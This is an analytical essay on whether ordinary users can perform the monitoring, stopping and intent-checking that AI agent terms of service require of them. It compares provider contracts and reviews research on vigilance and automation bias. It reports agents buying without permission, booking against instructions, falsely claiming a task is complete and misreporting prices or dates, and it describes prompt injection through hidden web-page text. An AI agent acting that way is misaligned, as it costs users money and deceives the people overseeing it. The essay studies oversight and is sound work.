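# Can ordinary users do the supervising that AI agent terms of service require of them?

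## What does it mean to supervise an AI agent under its terms of service?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as browsing, sending messages, changing files or buying things, whereas a chatbot only answers. Agents are now an ordinary consumer product. Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI opened its personal agents, called dots, to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026 and offered them for the first time in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Meta's Muse and an assistant from the startup Instinct compete with it.

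The companies that offer agents, the providers, write terms of service that make the user responsible for much of the supervising. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for instance, make the user responsible for what a dot does and require the user to oversee it. This work consists of three supervision duties. Monitoring means watching or reviewing an agent's actions to notice mistakes. Stopping means interrupting the agent, or taking over from it, before a mistake does harm. Intent verification means checking that what the agent plans or has done is what the user meant.

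### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a model that looks at a screenshot, reasons about the next step based on what it has already seen and done, and then clicks, scrolls or types. It repeats these steps until it judges the task finished or needs something from the user. Later systems can move through the loop faster. According to OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, a model can now return several actions in one batch, all of which the software carries out before it takes another screenshot. A person following along may therefore see the result of a batch without seeing each click.

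Often nobody is watching while an AI agent works. Each of OpenAI's dots has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). Dots and Muse can both reach a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026). So an agent can start a task from an old email and end up charging a card while the user is asleep.

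An agent reads other people's text as it works, which creates a risk peculiar to agents called prompt injection. Someone places instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent may obey them against the user's wishes. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives the example of a malicious prompt in the invisible elements of a web page, which could trick the agent into passing private data to an attacker or taking a harmful action on a site where the user has logged in. OpenAI's guide tells developers to treat everything on the screen as untrusted and to count only the user's direct instructions as permission.

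Providers build in pauses such as approval requests, where the agent stops and asks the user to allow an action. The same guide recommends asking immediately before the risky step (confirming a payment, sending a message, deleting data) and doing as much safe work as possible first. The user has to take over entirely for a few steps, such as the last one in changing a password. Consumer products have other controls too. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, lists a visible record of the agent's actions and a way to pause or stop it at any time. According to the entry, the agent sometimes goes ahead anyway when it asks for feedback and gets none.

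### A trip booked for the wrong week

Suppose a school moves its spring holiday, and a parent tells an agent with access to email and a credit card to rebook the family's trip for the new holiday week, for under $1,200. The agent searches the mailbox and finds two messages from the school, a draft calendar that puts the holiday in the week of 5 April and a final notice that puts it in the week of 12 April. It takes the dates from the draft. It then finds flights for $1,140, enters the card number and buys non-refundable tickets for the wrong week. By the time the parent looks, any free-cancellation period has run out.

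| Moment | What the parent could see | Duty that could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search, if the agent sets out a plan | Travel dates of 5 to 11 April | Intent verification |
| During the search | The agent opening the draft calendar, then entering 5 April on the airline's site | Monitoring, followed at once by stopping |
| At checkout, if the agent sends an approval request | Dates, price and fare conditions, so far as the request lists them | Intent verification, followed by a refusal |
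| After payment | The airline's confirmation email and the card charge | Monitoring, too late to prevent the loss |

The table lists stopping only together with other items, because a stop button does not help a user who has not noticed a problem. The price limit does not help either. It was the easiest part of the instruction for a machine to check, and the agent kept to it. The agent got the meaning of "the new holiday week" wrong, which the parent knew but the agent had to work out.

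The parent could have typed the dates. Clear instructions help, or at least helped early models. In OpenAI's trials in January 2025, its agent found a suitable London concert hall in eight of ten attempts when the request spelled out the hours and pointed to the site's filters, and in three of ten when it did not. But users can clear up each ambiguity in advance only if they know where the agent will go wrong.

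Agents have made errors of this kind in tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that agents in flight-booking tasks booked business class against instructions and charged the wrong credit card, with no way to reverse the payment. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes included a violation of some kind. These agents worked for the company, not the customer, and the models are at least a generation old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a dot would misbook a trip today. But one category of fault in the study, misreporting prices, dates or confirmation numbers, still matters for supervision, because a user who checks only the agent's own summary would be checking against a false account.

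### The contract behind the agent

The parent agreed to the provider's terms without negotiating them. A standard-form contract is one that one side writes and the other can take or leave, and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are a typical specimen. A person accepts them by using the service. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user, and a user who dislikes a change must stop using the service. (Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms.)

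Three kinds of clause in such contracts largely determine how much money a user can recover after a mistake. An "as is" clause removes promises about quality. OpenAI gives no warranty that its services will be accurate or free of error, so a customer cannot simply argue that the product fell short of what the company promised. If a claim survives anyway, a liability cap limits the amount. OpenAI's cap is the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months. A parent who has paid $20 a month for a full year could recover at most $240 of the $1,140, and one who subscribed three months ago at most $100. A third clause excludes indirect losses, which might include a hotel booking that the family can no longer use.

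An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually when an outsider sues. If an agent sent a defamatory email and its target sued the provider, a user who had given an indemnity would have to reimburse the provider, and a cap on the provider's liability would not limit what the user owed. OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from businesses and organisations, but practice varies among other providers. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools and found that Replit, for one, requires users to cover any loss it incurs from their use of its platform. These tools are for software developers, so the comparison shows only how far such a clause can reach.

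All of these clauses apply only as far as the law allows, and OpenAI's terms include this limit. A supervision clause gives the provider the additional argument that the user caused the loss, which may matter most when a court refuses to apply the disclaimer or the cap.

### A duty, or only a rule about who pays

A clause stating that the user "is responsible for reviewing the agent's actions" could create a legal duty, so that the provider has a claim against a user who fails to review them. It could also only determine who bears a loss.

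If the words are a promise, the parent who did not review has broken the contract. The Utah Supreme Court explained in *Mind & Motion v. Celtic Bank* (2016), quoted in Weil's *Making Sure the Intended Conditions to Your Contractual Obligations are Actually Conditions*, that failure to perform a covenant (a promise in a contract) generally gives the other side a remedy. Here the provider has lost nothing, so its claim would be worth little. The claim would be worth more if the agent had spammed a thousand strangers and the provider had had to compensate them. OpenAI can also penalize the user without a lawsuit, because it reserves the right to suspend or close the account of anyone who breaches its terms, which include the service terms on dots.

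A contract can also make supervision a condition. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law reproduced in part in Open Casebook's *Breach*, defines a condition as an uncertain event that must occur before performance becomes due. If a provider refunds booking mistakes only if the user has confirmed the dates, a parent who skipped the confirmation would lose the refund but would owe the provider nothing. A New York appeals court ruled in 1983 that the failure of a condition is not a breach unless the party also promised that the condition would occur, according to LexPlug's *Merritt Hill Vineyards, Inc. v. Windy Heights Vineyard, Inc*. OpenAI's terms for business customers similarly promise to cover them against certain intellectual-property claims, but not if they ignored or switched off the relevant safety features.

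On the weakest reading, the clause only leaves a loss with whoever suffered it. Contract law has a close parallel in the "duty to mitigate", under which an injured party cannot recover damages for losses that reasonable steps would have avoided. Despite the name, nobody can sue over its breach. In *Darbishire v. Warran*, the English judge Pearson explained that the injured party is free to take the expensive course but must pay for it. A later court adopted his explanation in a judgment excerpted by Alexi, a legal research company.

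For the parent, the difference is whether losing $1,140 also brings a possible claim or a closed account. A bare allocation of loss can also be harsher than mitigation, which has a limit. The Restatement, as quoted in *Section 4.9 Avoidable Consequences* (2016), does not require anyone to take on "undue risk, burden or humiliation" to keep a loss down. Under a bare allocation, the parent would bear the $1,140 even if no amount of reviewing could have caught the mistake.

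Under the Utah court's rule of thumb, "must", "shall" and "agree" tend to create promises, while "if" and "provided that" tend to create conditions, but the rule does not cover "responsible for". A person or a company has to bear the loss, because software cannot be liable. Stern and Greenwood add in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that a provider which operates a shopping agent might itself count as the customer's agent in the older legal sense, like an estate agent, and would then owe the customer loyalty and care. A court's decision on this would depend on the terms and on who configured what.

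### When a user can discharge a duty

Much of the appeal of leaving the loss with users rests on the assumption that they could have prevented it. That assumption can be tested, even though a provider might reply that its clause only determines who pays and never required anyone to watch the agent. A duty is dischargeable, as the term is used here, if a typical user can perform it well enough to prevent most of the harm it is aimed at, with the information, time, skill and controls actually available. For a duty to be dischargeable, five conditions must all hold.

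1. The user can see the relevant facts. The parent needs the travel dates on the screen, and a prompt injection in invisible text fails this condition outright.
2. The user can understand them. "5 April" is easy to read, but recognising it as wrong means remembering which of the school's two messages was final.
3. The user has the time. A batch of actions that ends in a purchase may leave seconds, or the request may arrive during a meeting.
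4. The user has a control that works. A stop button has to take effect before the airline charges the card.
5. The user gains enough to make the effort reasonable.

Four of these adapt an existing account of human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively only if they have causal power over it, enough knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), self-control and fitting intentions. Seeing and understanding are the two halves of epistemic access, and they deserve separate tests because users of agents often have one without the other. A working control provides causal power, which the paper distinguishes from "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that malfunctions. Time affects several of the paper's conditions, since a person with only seconds to react may not understand the problem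 or manage to intervene.

People's sense of their own responsibility is also linked to how much control they have. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of consumer terms for generative AI, makes a similar complaint about visibility, arguing that content rules place liability on users who cannot tell which content will trigger a violation.

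The fifth condition departs from Sterz and colleagues, who wrote mainly about high-risk systems with an assigned overseer and asked whether the overseer wants to reduce risk. Consumers already want to keep their money, so the condition here is whether a check is worth making. A check is worth making when the chance of an error, times the loss, times the chance that the check catches it, exceeds the cost of the effort. Suppose one booking in a hundred goes wrong and a two-minute look at the dates catches four errors in five. On a $1,140 purchase, the check saves about $9 on average and takes 67 cents' worth of time at $20 an hour. On a $15 grocery order, the same check saves only 12 cents, so it isn't worth the time. Watching the agent for an entire twenty-minute booking takes $6.67 worth of time. That might still be worthwhile by this calculation, but the parent could probably have booked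 the flights without an agent in those twenty minutes.

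## What exactly do the terms ask users to do?

Whether users can fulfil a duty to supervise depends on what it requires, and providers word it quite differently. Among those that put it in a contract, OpenAI goes into the most detail. It added a section on dots to its service terms between 11 September and 17 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms and logs the changes.

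Under the 13 November version of OpenAI's terms, the user decides what access, authority and instructions a dot gets, and is responsible for what it does and shares on the user's behalf. The user is also responsible for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes giving clear instructions, setting "appropriate limits" and reviewing the dot's actions and messages.

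OpenAI is stricter about money. Users must give the dot suitable guidance on purchases, monitor their accounts and promptly raise any error with the bank or payment company. The wording may matter, because under the Utah court's rule of thumb, "must" indicates a promise more clearly than "responsible for" does. So the parent who booked the wrong week would more clearly breach the terms by never opening the card statement than by never reviewing the dot's search of the mailbox, even though the statement comes too late to save the fare.

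In a separate section on the apps that users connect to ChatGPT, OpenAI tells users, in capital letters, not to enable an app unless they know and trust it and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy. If the same rule applies to the apps that a dot uses, a user who wants to connect ten of them has about twenty documents to read before enabling them.

### Testing, monitoring and independent confirmation

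The *Terms of Service* (2026, version of 27 October) of SpaceXSI, the company behind the chatbot Grok and until recently called xAI, refer to what an agent does as "Agentic Actions". These range from browsing and sending messages to dealing with financial institutions. The user is responsible for these actions and for any resulting "consequences, costs, or liabilities". SpaceXSI accepts no responsibility for the actions and does not promise that they will be accurate, safe or legal.

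The "as is" clause contains the supervision duty. It makes users solely responsible for the impact of using the service, "including ensuring appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring are in place". That wording would suit a company preparing to give Grok to its staff. A household has no test environment, and trying the agent on a harmless errand teaches a user little about how it will behave on a web page that contains a prompt injection. SpaceXSI also accepts users from the age of 13 if a parent agrees to the terms and takes responsibility for the child's use, so the person who has to arrange the testing may be a parent who has never opened the app.

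SpaceXSI separately makes users responsible for evaluating Grok's output, with human review and supervision, before they use or share it. Users can do this with a chatbot because they read the answer before deciding what to do with it. But an agent that writes and sends an email in one step shares the output before anyone can evaluate it.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, emphasizes checking the agent's actions. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since 8 October 2025, make users responsible for "all Actions" and warn that an action may contain errors or fail to "operate as you intended". Under the terms, users should not rely on an action until they have independently confirmed its accuracy.

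That instruction is clear enough for a chatbot's answer, since the user can look the fact up somewhere else. It is harder to apply to an action. The agent that booked the wrong week accurately reported which flights it bought and at what price. The parent needed to confirm, before the payment, that the dates matched the school's final notice. Anthropic does not specify when the confirmation has to happen, or how anyone relies on a purchase other than by letting the agent make it. The same terms also bar users from relying on Claude's actions to buy or sell securities, a rule that is much easier to follow.

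### Google's help page

The fullest instructions come from a document that is not a contract. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* is a help page for a feature with which the Gemini assistant carries out tasks in the Chrome browser. Before a task starts, the user should read Gemini's plan and check that Gemini has correctly understood the request, the web page and the user's personal information. Once it is running, the user should read confirmation requests closely and be "extra watchful" in four situations:

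- the task is important
- Gemini has signed in to a site with sensitive information, such as a bank's
- Gemini is using connected apps in the same chat
- a mistake "could be a problem"

The last item covers most of the tasks people would want an agent to do. Google calls monitoring the most important protection and warns that Chrome's safeguards "aren't intended to replace your monitoring". The user is responsible for Gemini's mistakes and for "unexpected results like purchases".

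Google also warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without permission, or say it has finished a task when it has not. Even a user who watches the whole task may never see a prompt injection, and at best will notice what Gemini does because of it.

A help page probably binds users less firmly than terms they have accepted. But after a loss, Google could use the page to show that it had warned the user, and a court might take the page as describing how a careful user behaves. Users of the other three companies' agents have firmer obligations and much less guidance on how to meet them.

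The table below compares the four documents. OpenAI's cap and indemnity come from its general terms of use. Google's cap comes from an April 2026 summary of its general terms by Loyal Agents, a research project on agents that would owe their users loyalty.

| | OpenAI (dots) | SpaceXSI (Grok) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (auto browse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type and date | Contract, 13 November 2026 | Contract, 27 October 2026 | Contract, 8 October 2025 | Help page, undated |
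| Monitor | Review actions and messages; monitor payment accounts | Ensure "appropriate" monitoring | No separate duty | Watch tasks, above all important and sensitive ones |
| Stop | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Offered as a control, not a duty |
| Verify intent | No separate duty beyond reviewing actions | Evaluate output before using or sharing it | Confirm accuracy independently before relying on an action | Check the plan; read confirmation requests closely |
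| Set limits | Clear instructions, "appropriate" limits, purchase guidance | "Appropriate" safeguards | No reliance on actions for securities trading | Assign only tasks the user is comfortable with |
| Report errors | Promptly, to the bank or payment company | Security breaches and unauthorised account use only | Unauthorised account access only | Optional feedback |
| Liability cap | Greater of $100 and 12 months' fees | Greater of $100 and all fees paid | Greater of $100 and 6 months' fees | Greater of $200 and 12 months' fees |
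| Indemnity from consumers | None | Claims and losses arising from use | Claims and losses arising from use, including actions | None on the help page |

None of the three contracts explicitly requires users to stop an agent. A provider could argue that the terms imply this duty, because monitoring an agent achieves little if the user doesn't stop it when necessary. But users would need a stop button that works in time to fulfil that duty, and the clauses on agents don't promise one.

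OpenAI directs users with a payment error to their bank, while SpaceXSI and Anthropic require reports only about account security. None of the three requires users to report a mistake such as an agent misreading a date, although only the provider could correct the agent.

The caps differ less in amount than in wording. For a customer who has paid $20 a month for a year, the cap is $240 at OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI, and $120 at Anthropic. SpaceXSI counts everything the customer has ever paid, so its cap keeps growing, but the customer would have to pay for 57 months before it covered the $1,140 flights. SpaceXSI also lifts the cap for its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

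The indemnities make a larger difference. In the example of the defamatory email, a Claude user could have to cover Anthropic's damages and reasonable legal fees without limit, while Anthropic's liability to that user would be capped at $120. If a dot sent the same email, a consumer would not face an indemnity claim from OpenAI, though the email's target could still sue the consumer directly.

### Shorter clauses from platforms

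Some platforms assign responsibility directly. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 9 October its users would be responsible for their use of the service, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". X said the change better reflected responsibilities that users already had. It matters to Grok users because SpaceXSI's consumer terms exclude Grok on X, so the same person can use Grok under two contracts, depending on the app.

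Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Days after Meta acquired it, the platform replaced a short set of rules with formal terms that make users solely responsible for their agents' "actions or omissions", as *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions* reports. Including "omissions" makes users responsible for what their agents fail to do, which is harder to catch by monitoring because nothing appears on the screen.

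MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet from Consensys, has a similar rule. People who let an agent use their Consensys credentials keep full legal and financial responsibility for everything it does, according to ConductAtlas' *User Responsibility for AI Agent Actions*. That is a summary of the contract, so it is a less reliable guide to the exact wording than the contract itself.

As described, these three clauses are bare allocations of loss, with no supervision duty that a user could perform or break.

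Providers can change such terms under pressure. Meta revised Muse's terms of use in talks with the CMA, the British competition and consumer regulator, before launching the agent in the UK in November. The regulator did not specify which clauses had changed, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026).

### Do providers accept any duties in return?

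A long list of duties for the user might look fairer if the provider took on some of its own. In April 2026, Loyal Agents checked the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for this and sorted them into four categories:

- **Express disclaimer:** the provider denies that it is the user's agent or partner, or that it owes the user a fiduciary duty (a legal duty of loyalty).
- **Implicit risk allocation:** the provider shifts risks to the user, such as the risk of relying on an answer, and accepts no duty of loyalty.
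- **Silence:** the terms contain neither an express disclaimer nor strong clauses that shift risk.
- **Accepted duties:** the provider volunteers defined duties, for example to take care, to disclose information or to ask for confirmation.

All four products fell into the category of implicit risk allocation, and paying for a subscription made no material difference. "Implicit" refers only to the refusal of loyalty, since the clauses that shift the risk are explicit.

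Loyal Agents found express disclaimers of agency only in contracts with businesses. OpenAI's agreement with business customers, for instance, describes the two sides as independent contractors, not agents. The consumer terms contain no such sentence, which leaves some room for Stern and Greenwood's argument that the provider might be the customer's legal agent.

The project recommends the category of accepted duties as a design target, so it was not a neutral observer, but anyone can check its result against the clauses. A bigger weakness is that the survey is out of date. SpaceXSI has since replaced the version of its terms that the project surveyed, and OpenAI had not yet written its section on dots. The classification would probably stand, because neither company accepts a duty of loyalty in its newer clauses on agents. Loyal Agents also points out that a company that builds an agent on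 another company's model can promise its customers more than the model's provider does.

### Agents for people who are doing something else

Companies sell agents largely by promising that the user won't have to be there. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises an agent for "billions of people" with "no learning curve" and no need for technical experience. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and negotiates for the user. It also acts on details the user mentioned only once, which makes intent verification harder. A parent who once mentioned a school's draft dates in a chat might not remember doing so by the time Muse uses them to book a flight.

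Meta gives users some ways to supervise Muse. The agent checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and it shows a complete record of what it has done and plans to do. Users can also limit its permissions to a particular task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). But Meta's executives acknowledged that people who have to approve every small action may start to approve reflexively, so Meta lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has authorised them before. Muse may then act under an old permission without asking again, and the user has to find the action in the record.

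Google suggests using auto browse to book travel and order food, and on the same page tells users that monitoring is their most important protection. Subscribers to its AI Pro plan can request up to 20 multi-step tasks a day, and AI Ultra subscribers up to 200. A person who used all 200 in a sixteen-hour day would have less than five minutes for each task, including the time to read the plan and check the result. Few people will request nearly that many, and many tasks will be trivial. With 20 tasks, a person would have 48 minutes for each, which is ample time to watch, but using all of it would take up the whole day.

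Gemini can also work on several tasks at once. When it needs the user to complete a step, it shows a notification at the top of the browser, which makes most sense if the user is looking at a different tab. If Gemini misreads a date and then runs into no problems, the user may get no notification before the next confirmation request. The parent's best chance to catch the mistake would have been to review the plan at the start, as Google tells users to do, provided the plan listed the dates.

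OpenAI's dots likewise keep working after the user closes the chat. The user can still fulfill a duty to review what the dots do if reviewing it afterwards is enough, but OpenAI's terms do not settle whether it is.

### How much oversight is "appropriate"?

OpenAI uses the word "appropriate" to describe oversight, limits and purchase guidance, but does not define it in the section on dots. SpaceXSI uses it to describe safeguards, testing and monitoring, also without defining it.

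One argument for leaving the word undefined is that a fixed rule, such as watching every step, would burden users now and become obsolete as agents improved. OpenAI's wording at least lets a user watch a $1,140 booking more closely than a $15 grocery order. Courts routinely apply similar standards, especially "reasonable care", and have worked out case by case what they require. But few people will sue for $240, so courts may take a long time to do the same for consumer agents.

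Users have to guess what counts as a potential consequence, which depends at least as much on what the agent can access as on the task. A dot that orders groceries may also be able to read the user's email, and a prompt injection on the shop's website could lead it to forward private messages. Nearly every task requires close oversight if "potential" refers to the worst that could happen, but few do if it refers to what is likely. The earlier calculation for the $15 order included only the likely loss on the order itself.

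The terms leave the timing just as open. "Reviewing actions and communications" could mean approving each one in advance, watching as the agent works, or reading a log the next morning. The next morning may be soon enough to catch a clumsy email to a friend, but it is too late to stop the purchase of a non-refundable ticket.

OpenAI ties the standard of oversight to the task and its consequences, and does not mention the user. Someone who works in computer security may recognise signs of a prompt injection that a newcomer would miss. The clause can be read as requiring the same oversight from both, or only what an ordinary customer could manage. Whether users can meet the duty may depend on which reading a court would choose.

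The terms also leave unclear how far users can rely on the product's own prompts. Suppose the dot asks the parent to approve the flights, and the parent does. OpenAI could argue that the parent accepted the dates, and the parent could argue that the task required no oversight beyond answering the request. If the dot never asked, the parent could claim to have had no reason to review anything. OpenAI could reply that its terms do not make the duty depend on a request.

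Prompt injection raises doubt about which actions the clauses cover. The three contracts refer to actions or content "on your behalf", and Anthropic's adds that actions are "based on your Inputs". SpaceXSI has users accept liability for the Agentic Actions "you direct", although a broader sentence nearby omits that qualification. If a stranger's hidden instruction causes an agent to send money to a thief, the user could reasonably argue that the agent was not acting on the user's behalf. A provider would answer that the user started the task and gave the agent access to the money. Google's help page weakens the user's argument by making the user responsible for whatever Gemini does during a task, including unexpected results.

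People will usually judge what was appropriate after a loss, when the missed check is obvious. The parent could have opened the school's final notice in ten seconds, but before the purchase had no particular reason to check that rather than the baggage rules, the choice of airport or the time of the return flight.

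## Can people notice an agent's mistakes by watching it?

OpenAI makes users responsible for reviewing what a dot does, and Google calls monitoring the most important protection in auto browse. Both rules rely on people usually noticing a mistake when they look. Psychologists began testing that assumption on radar operators in the 1940s, and researchers have recently begun testing it on people who use AI agents.

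### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force wanted to know why, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth built the Clock Test. A pointer moved around a blank dial one step per second and occasionally jumped two steps, and the observer reported each double jump. These came about 12 times in half an hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, or about once in every 150 movements.

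*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on tank crews, reports an experiment in which people's accuracy at detecting rare signals fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and later experimenters found it in many other tasks. At least half of the loss usually comes in the first 15 minutes, and in very demanding tasks the decline can start within the first few minutes.

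People also miss a larger share of signals when they are rarer, and when the harmless events around them come faster. Both conditions apply to a good agent, which makes few mistakes and may make a batch of clicks in seconds.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) applied these findings to industrial plants. Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens, so Bainbridge considered it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults. Plants needed automatic alarms instead, and somebody had to notice when an alarm stopped working. Bainbridge also argued that even an attentive operator would struggle to check the computer's work, because companies install the computer to do the job better than the operator can. The operator can't follow every decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look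 acceptable.

That second problem applies to some uses of consumer agents more than others. The parent who wanted to rebook the family trip could have booked the flights without help and was better placed than the agent to know which of the school's messages was final. A person who asks an agent to compare insurance policies because the policies are too hard to understand is more like Bainbridge's operator.

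The laboratory results may not fully apply to people watching agents. A booking takes minutes, not two hours, so the decline over time may hardly matter. In some experiments, people watching 6 to 36 sources of signals showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. But Mackworth's observers had a large advantage over the parent because they knew exactly what a signal looked like. The parent does not know in advance whether to look for a wrong date, a wrong airport or a bad fare condition.

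### Doing something else at the same time

Mackworth's observers only had to watch, but consumers use agents so that they can do other things. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little to catch its failures. They found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

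The review also covers automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does without checking it enough. This bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when the parent doesn't look at the dates because the agent reported no problem. It also leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice, as when the parent reads "new holiday week: 5 to 11 April" and approves it.

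Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. Google's advice to be "extra watchful" is an instruction of this kind, so there is little reason to expect it to help much. However, much of the research used simulated flight tasks and decision aids, and it doesn't indicate how large the effects would be for someone using a shopping agent.

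Practice does seem to help when it includes frequent signals. In several vigilance experiments, people who trained this way went on to detect more signals, even after the signals became rare. A provider could offer a similar practice mode, full of deliberate mistakes. It should not make the real agent worse for this purpose, since Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system if someone deliberately raised its failure rate.

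### Watching an agent use the web

Research on people supervising a web agent gives some support to the providers' view. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents and people on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that push visitors into choices they did not intend, such as an extra item in the shopping basket. Participants supervising an agent avoided more of these traps than the agent did alone, so a user who watches can prevent some harm.

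But supervising also made people less aware of the traps. Their attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen, and their mental workload rose. Most participants looked back and forth between the agent's written plan and its live actions, while some read only the plan. Participants tended to accept the agent's choices without much thought, but when it explicitly asked them to confirm something, such as an order, they almost always examined the action first. However, researchers were observing them in a study session, and someone who has used an agent for months may pay less attention to the same request.

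A person who notices a problem may still not know what caused it. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) asked six people at a large company to inspect screen recordings of web tasks that an agent had failed to complete, such as searching for flights, housing or products. All six found problems. Each took 14 to 16 minutes to examine three recordings, or about five minutes per task, and they often paused and replayed the video. They were still unsure about some of the causes. One participant could not tell whether a search box had failed to respond because of the agent or a glitch in the website.

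A web agent can make a mistake in just a click or two. Liu and colleagues describe one agent that tried to add adults to a hotel booking by clicking the "+" next to "children", and another that chose a round trip when the user had asked for a one-way flight. A user who looked away during either mistake would have had to find it later in the booking details.

The six participants had an easier job than a consumer in most respects. They knew that every task had gone wrong, so they never had to decide whether to look for a mistake. They could replay the recording, and they had no other work to do. All of them used language models daily, and their average age was 26. But explaining a failure takes longer than noticing one, so five minutes is probably too high an estimate for noticing alone. A better display can also speed up the search, as it did for 12 participants in *Overseeing Agents Without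 Constant Oversight* (2026). The agent in *ReUseIt* ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and a current agent's mistakes may be rarer and subtler.

### Checking the finished work

Since agents often work unattended, much of the monitoring that consumers do will consist of looking at the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how many errors people find this way. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks:

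- In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code.
- In two, it made an error that caused an automatic check to fail, and a comment pointed out the problem.
- In the other two, it made a silent error, which passed the check but broke one of the written requirements.

The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions. In one task with a silent error, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

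Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors (39%) and recognised another four but failed to fix them. A user only has to notice a problem to halt a purchase, so the more relevant figure for monitoring is the 32 errors (45%) that participants recognised.

Participants did something beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness does not explain the misses. But in 23 cases this was only a general check, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40 cases the participant tested a particular risk, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the error. For instance, someone could expose the refund error by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance came to zero. In five of the 35 cases, the participant did not recognise what the evidence on the screen meant.

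Participants also usually didn't realize when they had missed the silent error. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had left it in place. The time they spent was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had dealt with the error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on the others.

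They improved with feedback. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Consumers rarely get feedback like this. Nobody tells them which mistakes they overlooked, though a mistake may come to light by itself.

Knowing the subject also helped. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that using a dot regularly won't necessarily make people good at checking it, and that they will check it better on tasks they understand.

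The participants were 19 to 35 years old and could program, so they were not typical consumers. Reading a date on a booking page is also much easier than finding a flaw in code, and even among these tasks, participants fixed 8% of the errors in one and 75% in another. The 45% is therefore a poor estimate for flight bookings. But people reviewing a booking, like the participants, probably tend to make checks that would not reveal the actual error. The parent might check the price, the passengers' names and the departure airport, find them all correct, and feel sure that the booking is right.

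Professional developers have more practice supervising agents than almost anyone. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them in July and August 2025. All had used coding agents, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. They set limits for the agent, planned the work with it and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched it in real time. When they did look, they mostly skimmed, or reacted to an indirect sign of trouble such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect the developers watched so little because they gave the agent small tasks that it finished quickly.

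Reviewing the results was also hard because the developers had not written the code, there was a lot of it, and after each correction they felt they had to reread all of it in case the agent had changed something else. One developer still read and approved every line. Others took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or passed tests as proof that the code worked.

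These interviews show what developers reported doing, not how many errors they caught. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, and agents have changed a lot since. But developers can compare two versions of a file, run tests and restore an earlier version, whereas the parent can't get back the money spent on a non-refundable ticket. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other kinds of users to have more trouble than their participants.

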